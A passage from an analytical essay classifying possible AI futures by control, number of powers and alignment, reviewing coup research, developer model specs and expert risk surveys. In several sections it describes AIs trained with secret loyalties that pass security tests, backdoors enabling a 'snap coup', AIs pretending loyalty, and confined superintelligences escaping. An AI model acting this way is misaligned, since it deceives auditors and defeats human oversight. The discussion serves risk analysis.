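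It would act where these improved wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about.

Yudkowsky wants to give programmers no more say than anyone else and to remove people's reasons for fighting over the AI's starting goals. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. Neither he nor the programmers could persuade the other side to adopt their values, but both might accept a procedure that consulted everyone, because each would want the other to follow it.

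The proposal is hard to place in a typology of outcomes because it specifies a procedure. Following humanity's improved wishes might mean replacing that procedure with a constitution, a system of direct voting, or nothing. It might also mean extending citizenship to chimpanzees or giving every person a separate AI. The procedure in the table's sixth row could therefore lead to the outcomes in several other rows.

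The result could also be terrible. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people turn out to care about kindness. The other 80% might give everyone the right to create and torture conscious minds, or remove the 20% from the process. He refuses to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the AI, since the programmers would then be deciding for humanity. He would allow, at most, a final judge who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks some rights should hold whatever the majority wants.

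### Misalignment or misuse

A misaligned superintelligence may take power from people, but whoever an aligned one serves may use it to dominate everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this dilemma. The paper uses the term "AGI" but defines it as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans.

Some illustrative numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and people have a 20% chance of causing one with an aligned AI. The table shows what happens if better research raises the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%:

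| Chance of alignment | Catastrophe from misalignment | Catastrophe from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% | 23% |

Misuse becomes more likely, but the total risk falls. If people had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe with an aligned AI, the total risk would rise from 55% to 59%. So whether alignment research makes the world safer depends on who would control the aligned AI.

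Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the group whose goals an AI shares its "alignment target". The danger is to everyone outside that group, so in theory a target that included every being whose interests matter morally would remove it.

Whom an AI serves can change. Developers can take an AI aligned with everyone and use the same techniques to retrain it to serve themselves, and users may find ways around its safeguards. Safety researchers often want AIs to accept correction, but this also makes them easier to redirect. The human control in Druzin and colleagues' best cell would therefore also let someone misuse the AI.

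The risk of misuse also depends on whether an AI updates its goals when its principals change theirs. An AI that does so stays aligned but can help with any scheme they think of. One with fixed goals stops being aligned when they change their minds, which makes it hard to use for a long series of new schemes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't know which kind current techniques tend to produce. They put more hope in measures that reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring outside risk assessments.

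### AI-enabled coups

A small group could become the principal by seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could help.

The first is open loyalty to a leader. AIs could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to join a coup. In one scenario, an army hurries to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders.

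AIs could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its internal AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually, armed forces might buy AIs that passed every security test but would obey the company's head in a coup. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the deception people could train into AIs was still basic and easy to discover. They expected it to become much harder to detect as AI advanced, especially if auditors had weaker AI than the company they were checking.

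Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AIs, which could plan strategy, design weapons or hack into military systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If so, executives with a four-month lead might have AI as far ahead of everyone else's as ChatGPT was ahead of GPT-2.

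These mechanisms can reinforce one another, since a leader with exclusive access could use openly loyal AIs to create secretly loyal ones. People could also stage a coup without solving alignment, by using AIs that only pretended to be loyal, and later lose power to them. A typology should therefore include worlds in which AIs only appear to serve a dictator.

Davidson and colleagues believe preparation could make the risk very low. They recommend auditing AIs for secret loyalties, giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, and buying military AIs from more than one supplier. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

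A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong copy of the study, suggested that leaders might use the fear of a coup as an excuse to gather more power, for example by putting allies in charge of AI companies or speeding up the race with China. Someone replied that only one person or a small group can win a contest for power, so almost everyone who joins it will lose. This gives most people a good reason to support safeguards, but it is less persuasive to the few who already have a good chance of winning.

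Powerful AI may also spread too widely. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that competitors' models, and eventually open models, will match it. A small group could then disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment without controlling an AI company. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among chosen institutions. This is safer than releasing models to everyone, but it requires someone to choose the institutions.

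### Whom developers say their models should serve

Davidson and colleagues also want developers' published rules to forbid AIs from helping with coups. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has such a rule. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Anthropic generally receives the most trust, but Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power.

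The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. Some of OpenAI's rules protect third parties, for example by ruling out help with mass surveillance.

Both companies therefore combine several rows of the table of principals. They rank themselves above their customers and limit what any of them can ask for, partly to protect everyone else. This arrangement is more reassuring than an AI that simply obeys its owner. But each company can rewrite its own rules, and the rules protect people only from models trained to follow them. Davidson and colleagues note that employees of AI companies use internal versions of their models with few safeguards.

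### Dividing resources between principals

Principals with different aims could also share the resources that a superintelligence makes available. Suppose group A wants to build as many flourishing settlements in space as possible, so its satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources. Group B wants a comfortable life in one place and is completely satisfied with 1%. On a scale from 0 to 100, they would score as follows:

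| Arrangement | A's share | B's share | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the sole principal | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Bargain | 99% | 1% | 99 | 100 |

The equal split gives B more than it has a use for, and the excess is 49% of all resources. The bargain nearly doubles A's satisfaction compared with the equal split, without making B worse off.

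If A already controls the AI, the bargain lowers its score by one point, so A would agree only if it cared about B or had already made a promise it couldn't break. Both groups have a much stronger reason to agree before they know who will win. If each has a 50% chance of becoming the sole principal, each would average 50 points without the bargain. With the bargain, one gets 99 and the other gets 100.

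Now suppose B uses its 1% for something A abhors, such as creating simulated minds that suffer. Let this cost A d points, so that the bargain gives A a score of 99 − d. Without a bargain, A scores 100 if it wins. If B wins, A has no resources and B still does what A abhors, so A scores −d. The average is 50 − d/2. The bargain is better for A only if 99 − d is greater than 50 − d/2, which means d must be below 98:

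| Points A loses (d) | A's score with the bargain | A's average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 50 |
| 20 | 79 | 40 |
| 150 | −51 | −25 |

In the last row, A would rather risk losing everything than let B have 1%. The groups could still agree if B accepted a ban on creating suffering minds and was equally happy doing something else. If B wants resources only to create those minds, no division will satisfy both groups. The bargain works well when people want different amounts, but it can fail when they care what others do.

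### Splitting the "good" cell

Dividing aligned worlds by whom the AI serves corrects forecasts that treat alignment as success. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that people will align superintelligence at 60%, and expects the AI to serve only a small group in a quarter of those worlds. The chance of an AI aligned with a broader public is then 45%. The other 15% includes dictatorships, which the forecaster would otherwise have counted as good outcomes.

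The division also helps people decide what to work on. Technical research can make an AI follow its principal, but people need laws and institutions to settle who the principal is. An official using a matrix with only one "aligned" cell could easily fund the research and neglect the institutions.

The objection is that this creates many worlds that nobody can tell apart in advance. With eight principals, the two aligned cells in the grid by Druzin and colleagues become 16. Until its real principal needed it, a secretly loyal AI would behave like one that served the public. Even an honest company AI might look the same while the company and the public wanted the same things. A forecaster would have little basis for dividing 60% among so many possibilities.

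This is a good reason to use fewer categories in a forecast. Dividing each of the two aligned cells into "serves a small group" and "serves people broadly" would make only four, and before superintelligence arrives, people can look for evidence about which is more likely. They can ask who can retrain the most capable AIs, whether those AIs refuse illegitimate orders from their own makers, and how many independent groups have access to them. The answers would show how easily someone could create a hidden loyalty, though they won't reveal one that is already well hidden.

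## Whether control, number of powers and alignment vary independently

An author who doesn't want to choose control, number of powers or alignment as the main division can cross all three, which gives eight worlds. Authors disagree about how much it matters whether such axes are independent. The Centre for Future Generations chose its variables to be causally independent. RAND, like Sullivan and Feldman, acknowledges that its axes affect one another but uses them anyway.

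### Four tests for an axis

*The Futures Toolkit*, a UK government guide for policy teams, tells them to choose uncertainties that matter for the policy and to make the two axes independent, so that the scenarios contrast. Each axis should be a continuum between two opposite outcomes. Working through the scenarios should also help the team recognise early warning signs later. This advice suggests four tests:

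1. The axis varies independently of the others, so learning the answer to one question doesn't change the odds on another.
2. It changes what people should do.
3. People could recognise the answer if it came about.
4. Its two ends, and the points between them, cover the whole range.

A team can use the toolkit's stress test to find out whether an axis changes what people should do. Groups mark each policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification in each scenario. If every policy gets the same marks at both ends of an axis, the team can drop that axis. Control, number of powers and alignment would all stay, because each affects how people should prepare.

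The three axes are less useful for recognizing which outcome has occurred. Outsiders could probably count the leading powers, but they might not notice a hidden ruler, like Tegmark's protector god, or an AI with a secret loyalty.

The number-of-powers axis also groups fragile arrangements with durable ones. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes two worlds with many powers. In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but politics or the interactions between AIs prevent it. In the ecosystem scenario, a singleton isn't possible, and many autonomous AIs depend on one another and are virtually unstoppable. A political upset could therefore end the multipolar world but not the ecosystem.

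Alignment is hard to treat as a yes/no question when there are several AIs. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, ten AGIs have a 35% chance of all being misaligned (0.9¹⁰) and a one in ten billion chance of all being aligned. In the other 65% of cases, some are aligned and some aren't, so a yes/no axis can't classify the outcome. Real AGIs would probably share training methods, and therefore faults, which makes mixed outcomes less likely. But mixed outcomes require more than one AGI, so the number of powers affects whether the alignment question has a yes-or-no answer.

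### The eight worlds

In the grid below, "human control" means the practical ability to reverse what AIs do. "Aligned" means aligned with humanity at large, so an AI that serves a dictator doesn't count as aligned.

*Tales of Takeover in CCF-World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a forecast that AI will advance quickly but without a sudden jump. In its "Good Ending", someone develops an AI as smart as the smartest humans, and within months millions of people have AI of that quality.

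| Control | Powers | Aligned with humanity | Nearest published scenario | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One | Yes | Tegmark's enslaved god, with good controllers | Strained |
| Human | One | No | A coup with loyal AIs, from Davidson and colleagues | Good |
| Human | Many | Yes | The Good Ending, from *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* | Strained |
| Human | Many | No | RAND's Cold War 2 | Good |
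| AI | One | Yes | Tegmark's benevolent dictator | Good |
| AI | One | No | Tegmark's zookeeper | Good |
| AI | Many | Yes | Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Strained |
| AI | Many | No | Gradual disempowerment, from Kulveit and colleagues | Good |

No cell is logically impossible, but three have scenarios that fit badly.

The enslaved god serves humanity only as long as its controllers want it to. If it would refuse a harmful order, they don't fully control it. Full control and full alignment are compatible only if the controller is humanity itself, perhaps through Bostrom's democratic world republic. No one seems to have written a scenario about such a world, though nothing rules it out and Forethought has suggested voting rules for a shared AGI project.

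The Good Ending is hard to sustain because each person's AI presumably serves that person, which serves humanity as a whole only if people's wishes don't clash too badly. States have the same problem, since none has much reason to build an AI that gives equal weight to a rival's citizens. This cell is unstable unless the powers agree to a binding treaty they can verify.

In the libertarian utopia, the AIs respect human property but don't particularly want humans to flourish. A better example would be a world with many AIs that do want this. The earlier arithmetic about growth suggests that such a world would also be unstable, because AIs that spend money on people fall behind those that reinvest everything. The kinder AIs could prevent this by policing the others, but a strong enough pact to do so would be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, as would a strong enough treaty between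 human powers. Worlds in both cells with many powers and aligned AIs therefore tend to end up with one power.

In the human-control cells, "not aligned" covers two situations. The AIs may serve a faction, as they do in the published scenarios that fill these cells, or they may have goals of their own while people keep them confined. Suppose a confined superintelligence has a 1% chance of escaping each year. One power would have about a 60% chance of holding its AI for 50 years, but ten powers, each with its own AI, would have less than a 1% chance of all succeeding (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A lasting world in which many powers confine such AIs is therefore close to impossible.

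### How the axes affect one another

Fast progress makes both a single power and a loss of human control more likely. It can widen a leader's advantage. It can also leave people very little time to solve the control problem, as Druzin and colleagues point out, if AI goes from below human intelligence to far above it in months or even minutes. A single power and a loss of human control would then tend to occur together because they share a cause, even if neither led to the other.

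Druzin and colleagues also mention the exception that people might have solved the problem beforehand. Some experts expect roughly this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that predicts very fast progress and a single winner that keeps control of its AI. The Good Ending is a different kind of exception, in which progress is fast and millions of people have powerful AI.

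Competition links the axes in the opposite direction, because it makes human control harder to keep when there are many powers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that companies will hand decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. Amadori and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that armies may do the same.

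Both links could be strong and still cancel out. Suppose AI takes control in 70% of worlds with one power, because progress was too fast, and in 70% of worlds with many, because competition eroded human control. Knowing the number of powers would then not help a forecaster predict who was in control. It would still help a policymaker, because a treaty to limit competition might help a great deal in a world with many powers and hardly at all in a world with one.

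Rivalry might also protect people. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) catalogues arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast, and a few speakers expect AIs with different goals to keep one another from dominating humanity. On this view, defensive AIs would be at least as smart as any attacker. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out early public resistance, and a ban could stop AI before competition eroded human control. A single power could also lose control if its officials, with no rival to fear, handed decisions to AI for convenience.

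The third link is between alignment and seizures of power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that nobody can use an AI to carry out a long, complicated plan unless the AI reliably follows it. Better methods for making AIs obey could therefore move the world from many powers to one, and from AIs that serve humanity to AIs that serve their operators. They quote the developers of constitutional AI, who acknowledged that their method, which trains a model on feedback from an AI, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Amadori and colleagues write that even a democracy that won the race could suffer a "snap coup", for instance if an engineer had put a backdoor into its AI.

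This link isn't inevitable either. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter would not help with a coup, and if all the powers obtained the new methods at once, none would gain a lead from them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider partial alignment, which might be enough to stop an AI from taking over but too little to make it useful to someone plotting a coup. They warn that partial alignment could just as well leave the risk of AI takeover almost unchanged while allowing a single catastrophic misuse.

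### What the links do to the probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 50% chance. If progress is fast, the forecaster expects one power in 80% of worlds and AI control in 80%. If progress is slow, both figures are 20%. At either speed, the number of powers and who has control are independent. The forecaster also expects the AIs to be aligned with humanity in half of the worlds under human control and in a tenth of those under AI control.

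Taken one axis at a time, this forecaster gives AI control 50%, one power 50% and alignment 30%. The table compares the actual forecast with what those three figures would imply if the axes were independent:

| World | If the axes were independent | With the links |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, one power, aligned | 7.5% | 8% |
| Human control, one power, not aligned | 17.5% | 8% |
| Human control, many powers, aligned | 7.5% | 17% |
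| Human control, many powers, not aligned | 17.5% | 17% |
| AI control, one power, aligned | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| AI control, one power, not aligned | 17.5% | 30.6% |
| AI control, many powers, aligned | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| AI control, many powers, not aligned | 17.5% | 14.4% |

The two worlds in which aligned AIs are in control fill a quarter of the grid but have only 5% of the probability. The most likely world is about 19 times as likely as the least likely one, but both would get a cell of the same size and probably a story of the same length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports a similar complaint from sceptics, who say that individually plausible steps in a detailed scenario can add up to an implausible whole. In this grid, "AI control", "many powers" and "aligned" are each plausible, but the forecaster thinks all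 three together are very unlikely.

A planner may still want a scenario for a world with a 1.6% probability if it would call for unusual preparations. But readers are misled when they treat eight equal cells as a rough forecast, or count the good cells to judge how hopeful to be.

### What divides the experts

Authors could choose better axes if they knew which questions experts actually disagree about. Amadori and colleagues collected experts' public statements, mostly from primary sources, and sorted them into three doctrines:

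- The dominance doctrine predicts that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and will probably die out or lose its power permanently.
- The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the basic structure of the economy or geopolitics.

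Two questions are enough to separate these doctrines: whether AI will advance far and fast enough to overturn the existing order, and, if it does, whether its operators can keep it under control. Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree about the pace of progress. Both think nobody could restrain a superintelligence without first solving alignment, but they disagree about whether anyone will solve it in time.

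The three doctrines cover only part of the eight-cell grid. Dominance corresponds to the cells with human control and one power, and extinction to those with AI control and no alignment. Replacement mostly falls outside the grid, because its proponents don't expect AI to become as transformative as superintelligence. None of the three includes an outcome in which a benevolent AI rules, or in which several powers each keep control of a superintelligence.

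Amadori and colleagues did the sorting themselves, so another team might have found two doctrines or four. They also don't count how many experts hold each view, and they acknowledge that many experts hedge. Hendrycks, for example, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they quote in support of dominance, but they also list him as giving an 80% chance of human extinction from loss of control.

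Truong and colleagues used a more systematic method. They gathered transcripts of nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews with AI researchers and executives, among others. Two language models independently broke each guest's arguments into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the point where the reasoning split.

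The version revised in September 2026 covers 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. In it, 40.1% of the disagreements about existential risk stemmed from causal claims and 25.7% from forecasts. The main causal dispute was whether people can design an advanced AI's behaviour or it will develop properties that its designers can't anticipate. Differences in moral values accounted for little of the disagreement.

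The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can control advanced AI. LeCun argued that AGI will arrive gradually, which will give people time to improve its guardrails, as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. His confidence about control thus depends partly on his forecast about pace. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can adequately control a superintelligence.

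Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But finding where two arguments diverge is harder, and Truong and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models attributed too many conflicts to causal beliefs, so the 40.1% figure may be too high. Podcast guests are also an odd sample of experts, although their opinions reach a very large audience.

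*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found a similar division between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs that make up each view are strongly correlated, but this doesn't prove that the corresponding events would occur together, because people may pick up a whole set of beliefs from their colleagues. The experts who saw AI as a tool were also less familiar with alignment research.

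### Comparing the experts' questions with the authors' axes

Control is the best match, since all three studies find that experts disagree about whether people can keep it. Experts also disagree about how fast and how far AI will progress, but the eight-cell grid leaves this out. By contrast, Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence at all, and the Centre for Future Generations arranged its final scenarios partly by pace.

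The experts in the podcast catalogue treat the number of powers mainly as a cause of other outcomes. Of the 29 optimistic arguments about whether people can engineer an AI's motives, alignment and control, four rely on rivalry or competition between AIs or their developers. On the pessimistic side, seven speakers argue that concentrated AI power would make authoritarian control possible. These speakers evidently don't think the axes are independent, since they use one to predict another.

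The question of whom an AI would serve comes up in a dispute over whether the main danger is human misuse or AIs that act on their own. The catalogue has 12 optimistic and 16 pessimistic arguments on this theme, so the division is real, though smaller than the one over control.

An axis can be worth using even if experts don't disagree about it. If every expert gave a coup a 50% chance, they would agree perfectly, yet the question would be as uncertain as possible. Studies of disagreement show which questions experts disagree on, so they are a good place to start when the aim is to help experts understand one another. Testing policies also requires the questions that leave everyone unsure.

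A survey of conditional forecasts would help both kinds of author. Researchers could ask experts how likely AI control is if there is one power and if there are many. The forecaster in the table would answer 68% and 32%, which shows that the axes are linked. If told to assume fast progress, the forecaster would answer 80% to both questions. The link would then be due entirely to pace. An author could ask about pace first and draw a separate grid for each answer. If the two answers still differed once pace was fixed, something else, such as competition, would have to link the axes.

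Such a survey would show only what experts believe. To test those beliefs, researchers would have to measure the links directly. They could check whether developers in close races remove human review sooner than developers with a comfortable lead, and whether leads widen when progress speeds up. They could also use weaker and stronger alignment methods to train secret loyalties into models, and see which loyalties auditors fail to find.

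## Outcome categories in expert surveys and forecasting questions

Surveys of AI experts usually ask how good or bad the outcome will be for humanity, on a five-step scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They rarely ask about control, how many powers there would be, or whom an AI would serve. The five-step scale is practical because researchers can divide 100% among five short labels without first reading twelve scenarios, and readers can compare groups and years if several surveys use the same labels.

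### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They kept the questionnaire short to get a high response rate, and avoided terms such as "singularity" that people might associate with a particular camp. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents answered with five probabilities meant to add up to 100%.

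The form defined the worst category, "extremely bad", as an existential catastrophe. These are the mean answers, in per cent:

| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
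| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

People from the conferences sent 115 of the 170 replies and were much more worried than the other two groups. If each group had counted equally, the mean for existential catastrophe would have been 14% instead of 18%.

Some people also refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the non-respondents, who were most of those invited, thought differently. They said they aimed to gauge opinion, not to make well-founded predictions.

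### The survey of thousands of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues have asked nearly the same question since 2016, but they set a higher threshold by asking respondents to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also label the worst category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which makes extinction an example of the category rather than its definition. Because of these changes and the different samples, the two surveys should not be read as a trend.

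In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. To avoid over-representing people with strong views on AI risk, they offered $50 and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded, and 2,704 of them answered the question about long-run impact.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Many researchers therefore take both extremes seriously, which would not have been visible if the survey had made them choose a single category.

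It is less clear whether researchers who have thought about the subject for longer are more worried. In one of the paper's tables, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of such machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for what appears to be the same group is 5%. Both can't be right for the same group, because the median must be above 10% if 71% answered above 10%. On a separate question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 9% among those who had thought a lot and 5% among those who had thought little, which suggests a modest difference.

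### Why the medians don't add up to 100%

Grace and colleagues report the median for each of the five categories in several groups of researchers. These medians add up to only 75% for academics and about 83% for researchers in industry. Each respondent's answers add up to 100%, but the medians don't have to, because the median respondent for one category is usually a different person from the median respondent for another.

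Three respondents are enough to show this:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| **Median** | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 5% | **60%** |
| **Mean** | 28.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 13.3% | 21.7% | **100%** |

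The medians for separate categories need not add up to 100%, so the missing 40 points are not the probability of a sixth outcome. The total can also exceed 100%. If three people divide their probability among three categories as 50–50–0, 50–0–50 and 0–50–50, every median is 50% and the total is 150%.

Means always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but a few extreme answers can change them a lot. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used the same scale in 2019, found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome and a mean of 7%. In the example above, the median is 5% even though one person in three expects disaster. Readers therefore also need the spread of answers. In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%, and according to Grace and colleagues' preprint, one in ten gave it at least 25%.

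### How wording changes the answers

Besides the scale, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups should come mostly from the wording.

| Event | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
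| "Extremely bad" on the five-step scale | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet it received a mean probability 3.2 points higher. The gap is about 2.7 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it ran in the same direction in 2022. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as happens with detailed scenarios. The median was also twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in their answers can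 produce that difference.

The other oddity is that "extremely bad" seems to be the broadest category but received the lowest mean. Unsure respondents may start from an even split, which is 20% for each step of a five-step scale but 50% for a yes-or-no question. Some may also think that disempowerment need not be extremely bad, for instance if a benevolent AI ruled. Others may have been thinking of disasters that happen before machines can do every task, and the scale excludes those disasters. The data can't separate these explanations.

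Grace and colleagues point out that the medians for all these questions are close, and suggest that most of the probability assigned to "extremely bad" outcomes represents extinction or disempowerment, though the means make this less certain. Other writers have gone further and treated the whole category as if it meant only the example given for it. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes its 2% median for "extremely bad" as a figure for human extinction, although respondents may have had other outcomes in mind.

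Extinction by itself tends to receive lower probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others, who asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Karger and others also found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI could differ by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

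This gives some support to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objected to how the extinction question was framed. Grace and colleagues reply that experts with quantitative training may be less easily swayed by framing, but they didn't test this by showing some researchers the odds of other disasters first.

The sample can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question about extinction or disempowerment for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the surveys also differed in wording, answer format and date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes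 a probability above 10%. It compares the group to junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community.

### Newer forecasts with narrower questions

In 2024, AI Impacts repeated its survey of thousands of researchers, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its questions are mostly narrower than the five-step scale.

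The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. One question was only about the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century" like electricity, a 24% chance that it would be a technology of the millennium like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. A separate question was whether AI would be good or bad for the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a positive effect.

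In May and June, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
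| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures show how much the forecast depends on a question people will be able to answer fairly soon. They don't prove that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by a factor of five, since worlds with slow progress may also differ in other ways, such as having stricter laws.

It would also be a mistake to set the 10% for this catastrophe beside the 5% from the 2023 survey and conclude that experts have become twice as worried. The questions cover different worlds:

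| World | "Extremely bad" | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Extinction | Over 10% die within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suddenly kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic made with AI kills 20% of people, and the rest recover | Depends on the respondent | No | No | Yes |
| A kindly AI rules, and nobody can overrule it | Depends on the respondent | Probably | No | No |
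| A dictator uses obedient AIs to rule everyone forever | Probably | Unclear | No | No |

Only the first world counts under every question. The third and fourth are central to most of the schemes by Tegmark, Druzin and colleagues, and others, but a forecast of mass death leaves them out. The institute partly covers this gap by asking about authoritarian government. Experts give a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This outcome could include a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power, but also one that was voted out five years later.

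Even a panel of regular forecasters can produce numbers that are easy to misreport. In 2025, the institute described three speeds of AI progress and asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each matched reality. It first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), critics objected and the institute changed the text to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose that description. This is a different claim, because someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress would give it no chance of winning a majority.

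### Describing a world and judging it

The five-step scale combines two questions: what will happen, and how good it would be. Suppose that Nora and Omar agree exactly about the future, but Nora would welcome a civilisation of AIs as humanity's worthy descendants and Omar would not:

| World | Probability, according to both | Nora's judgement | Omar's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in charge and flourish | 40% | Extremely good | Extremely good |
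| AIs gently replace humans and flourish | 40% | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
| Little changes | 20% | Neutral | Neutral |

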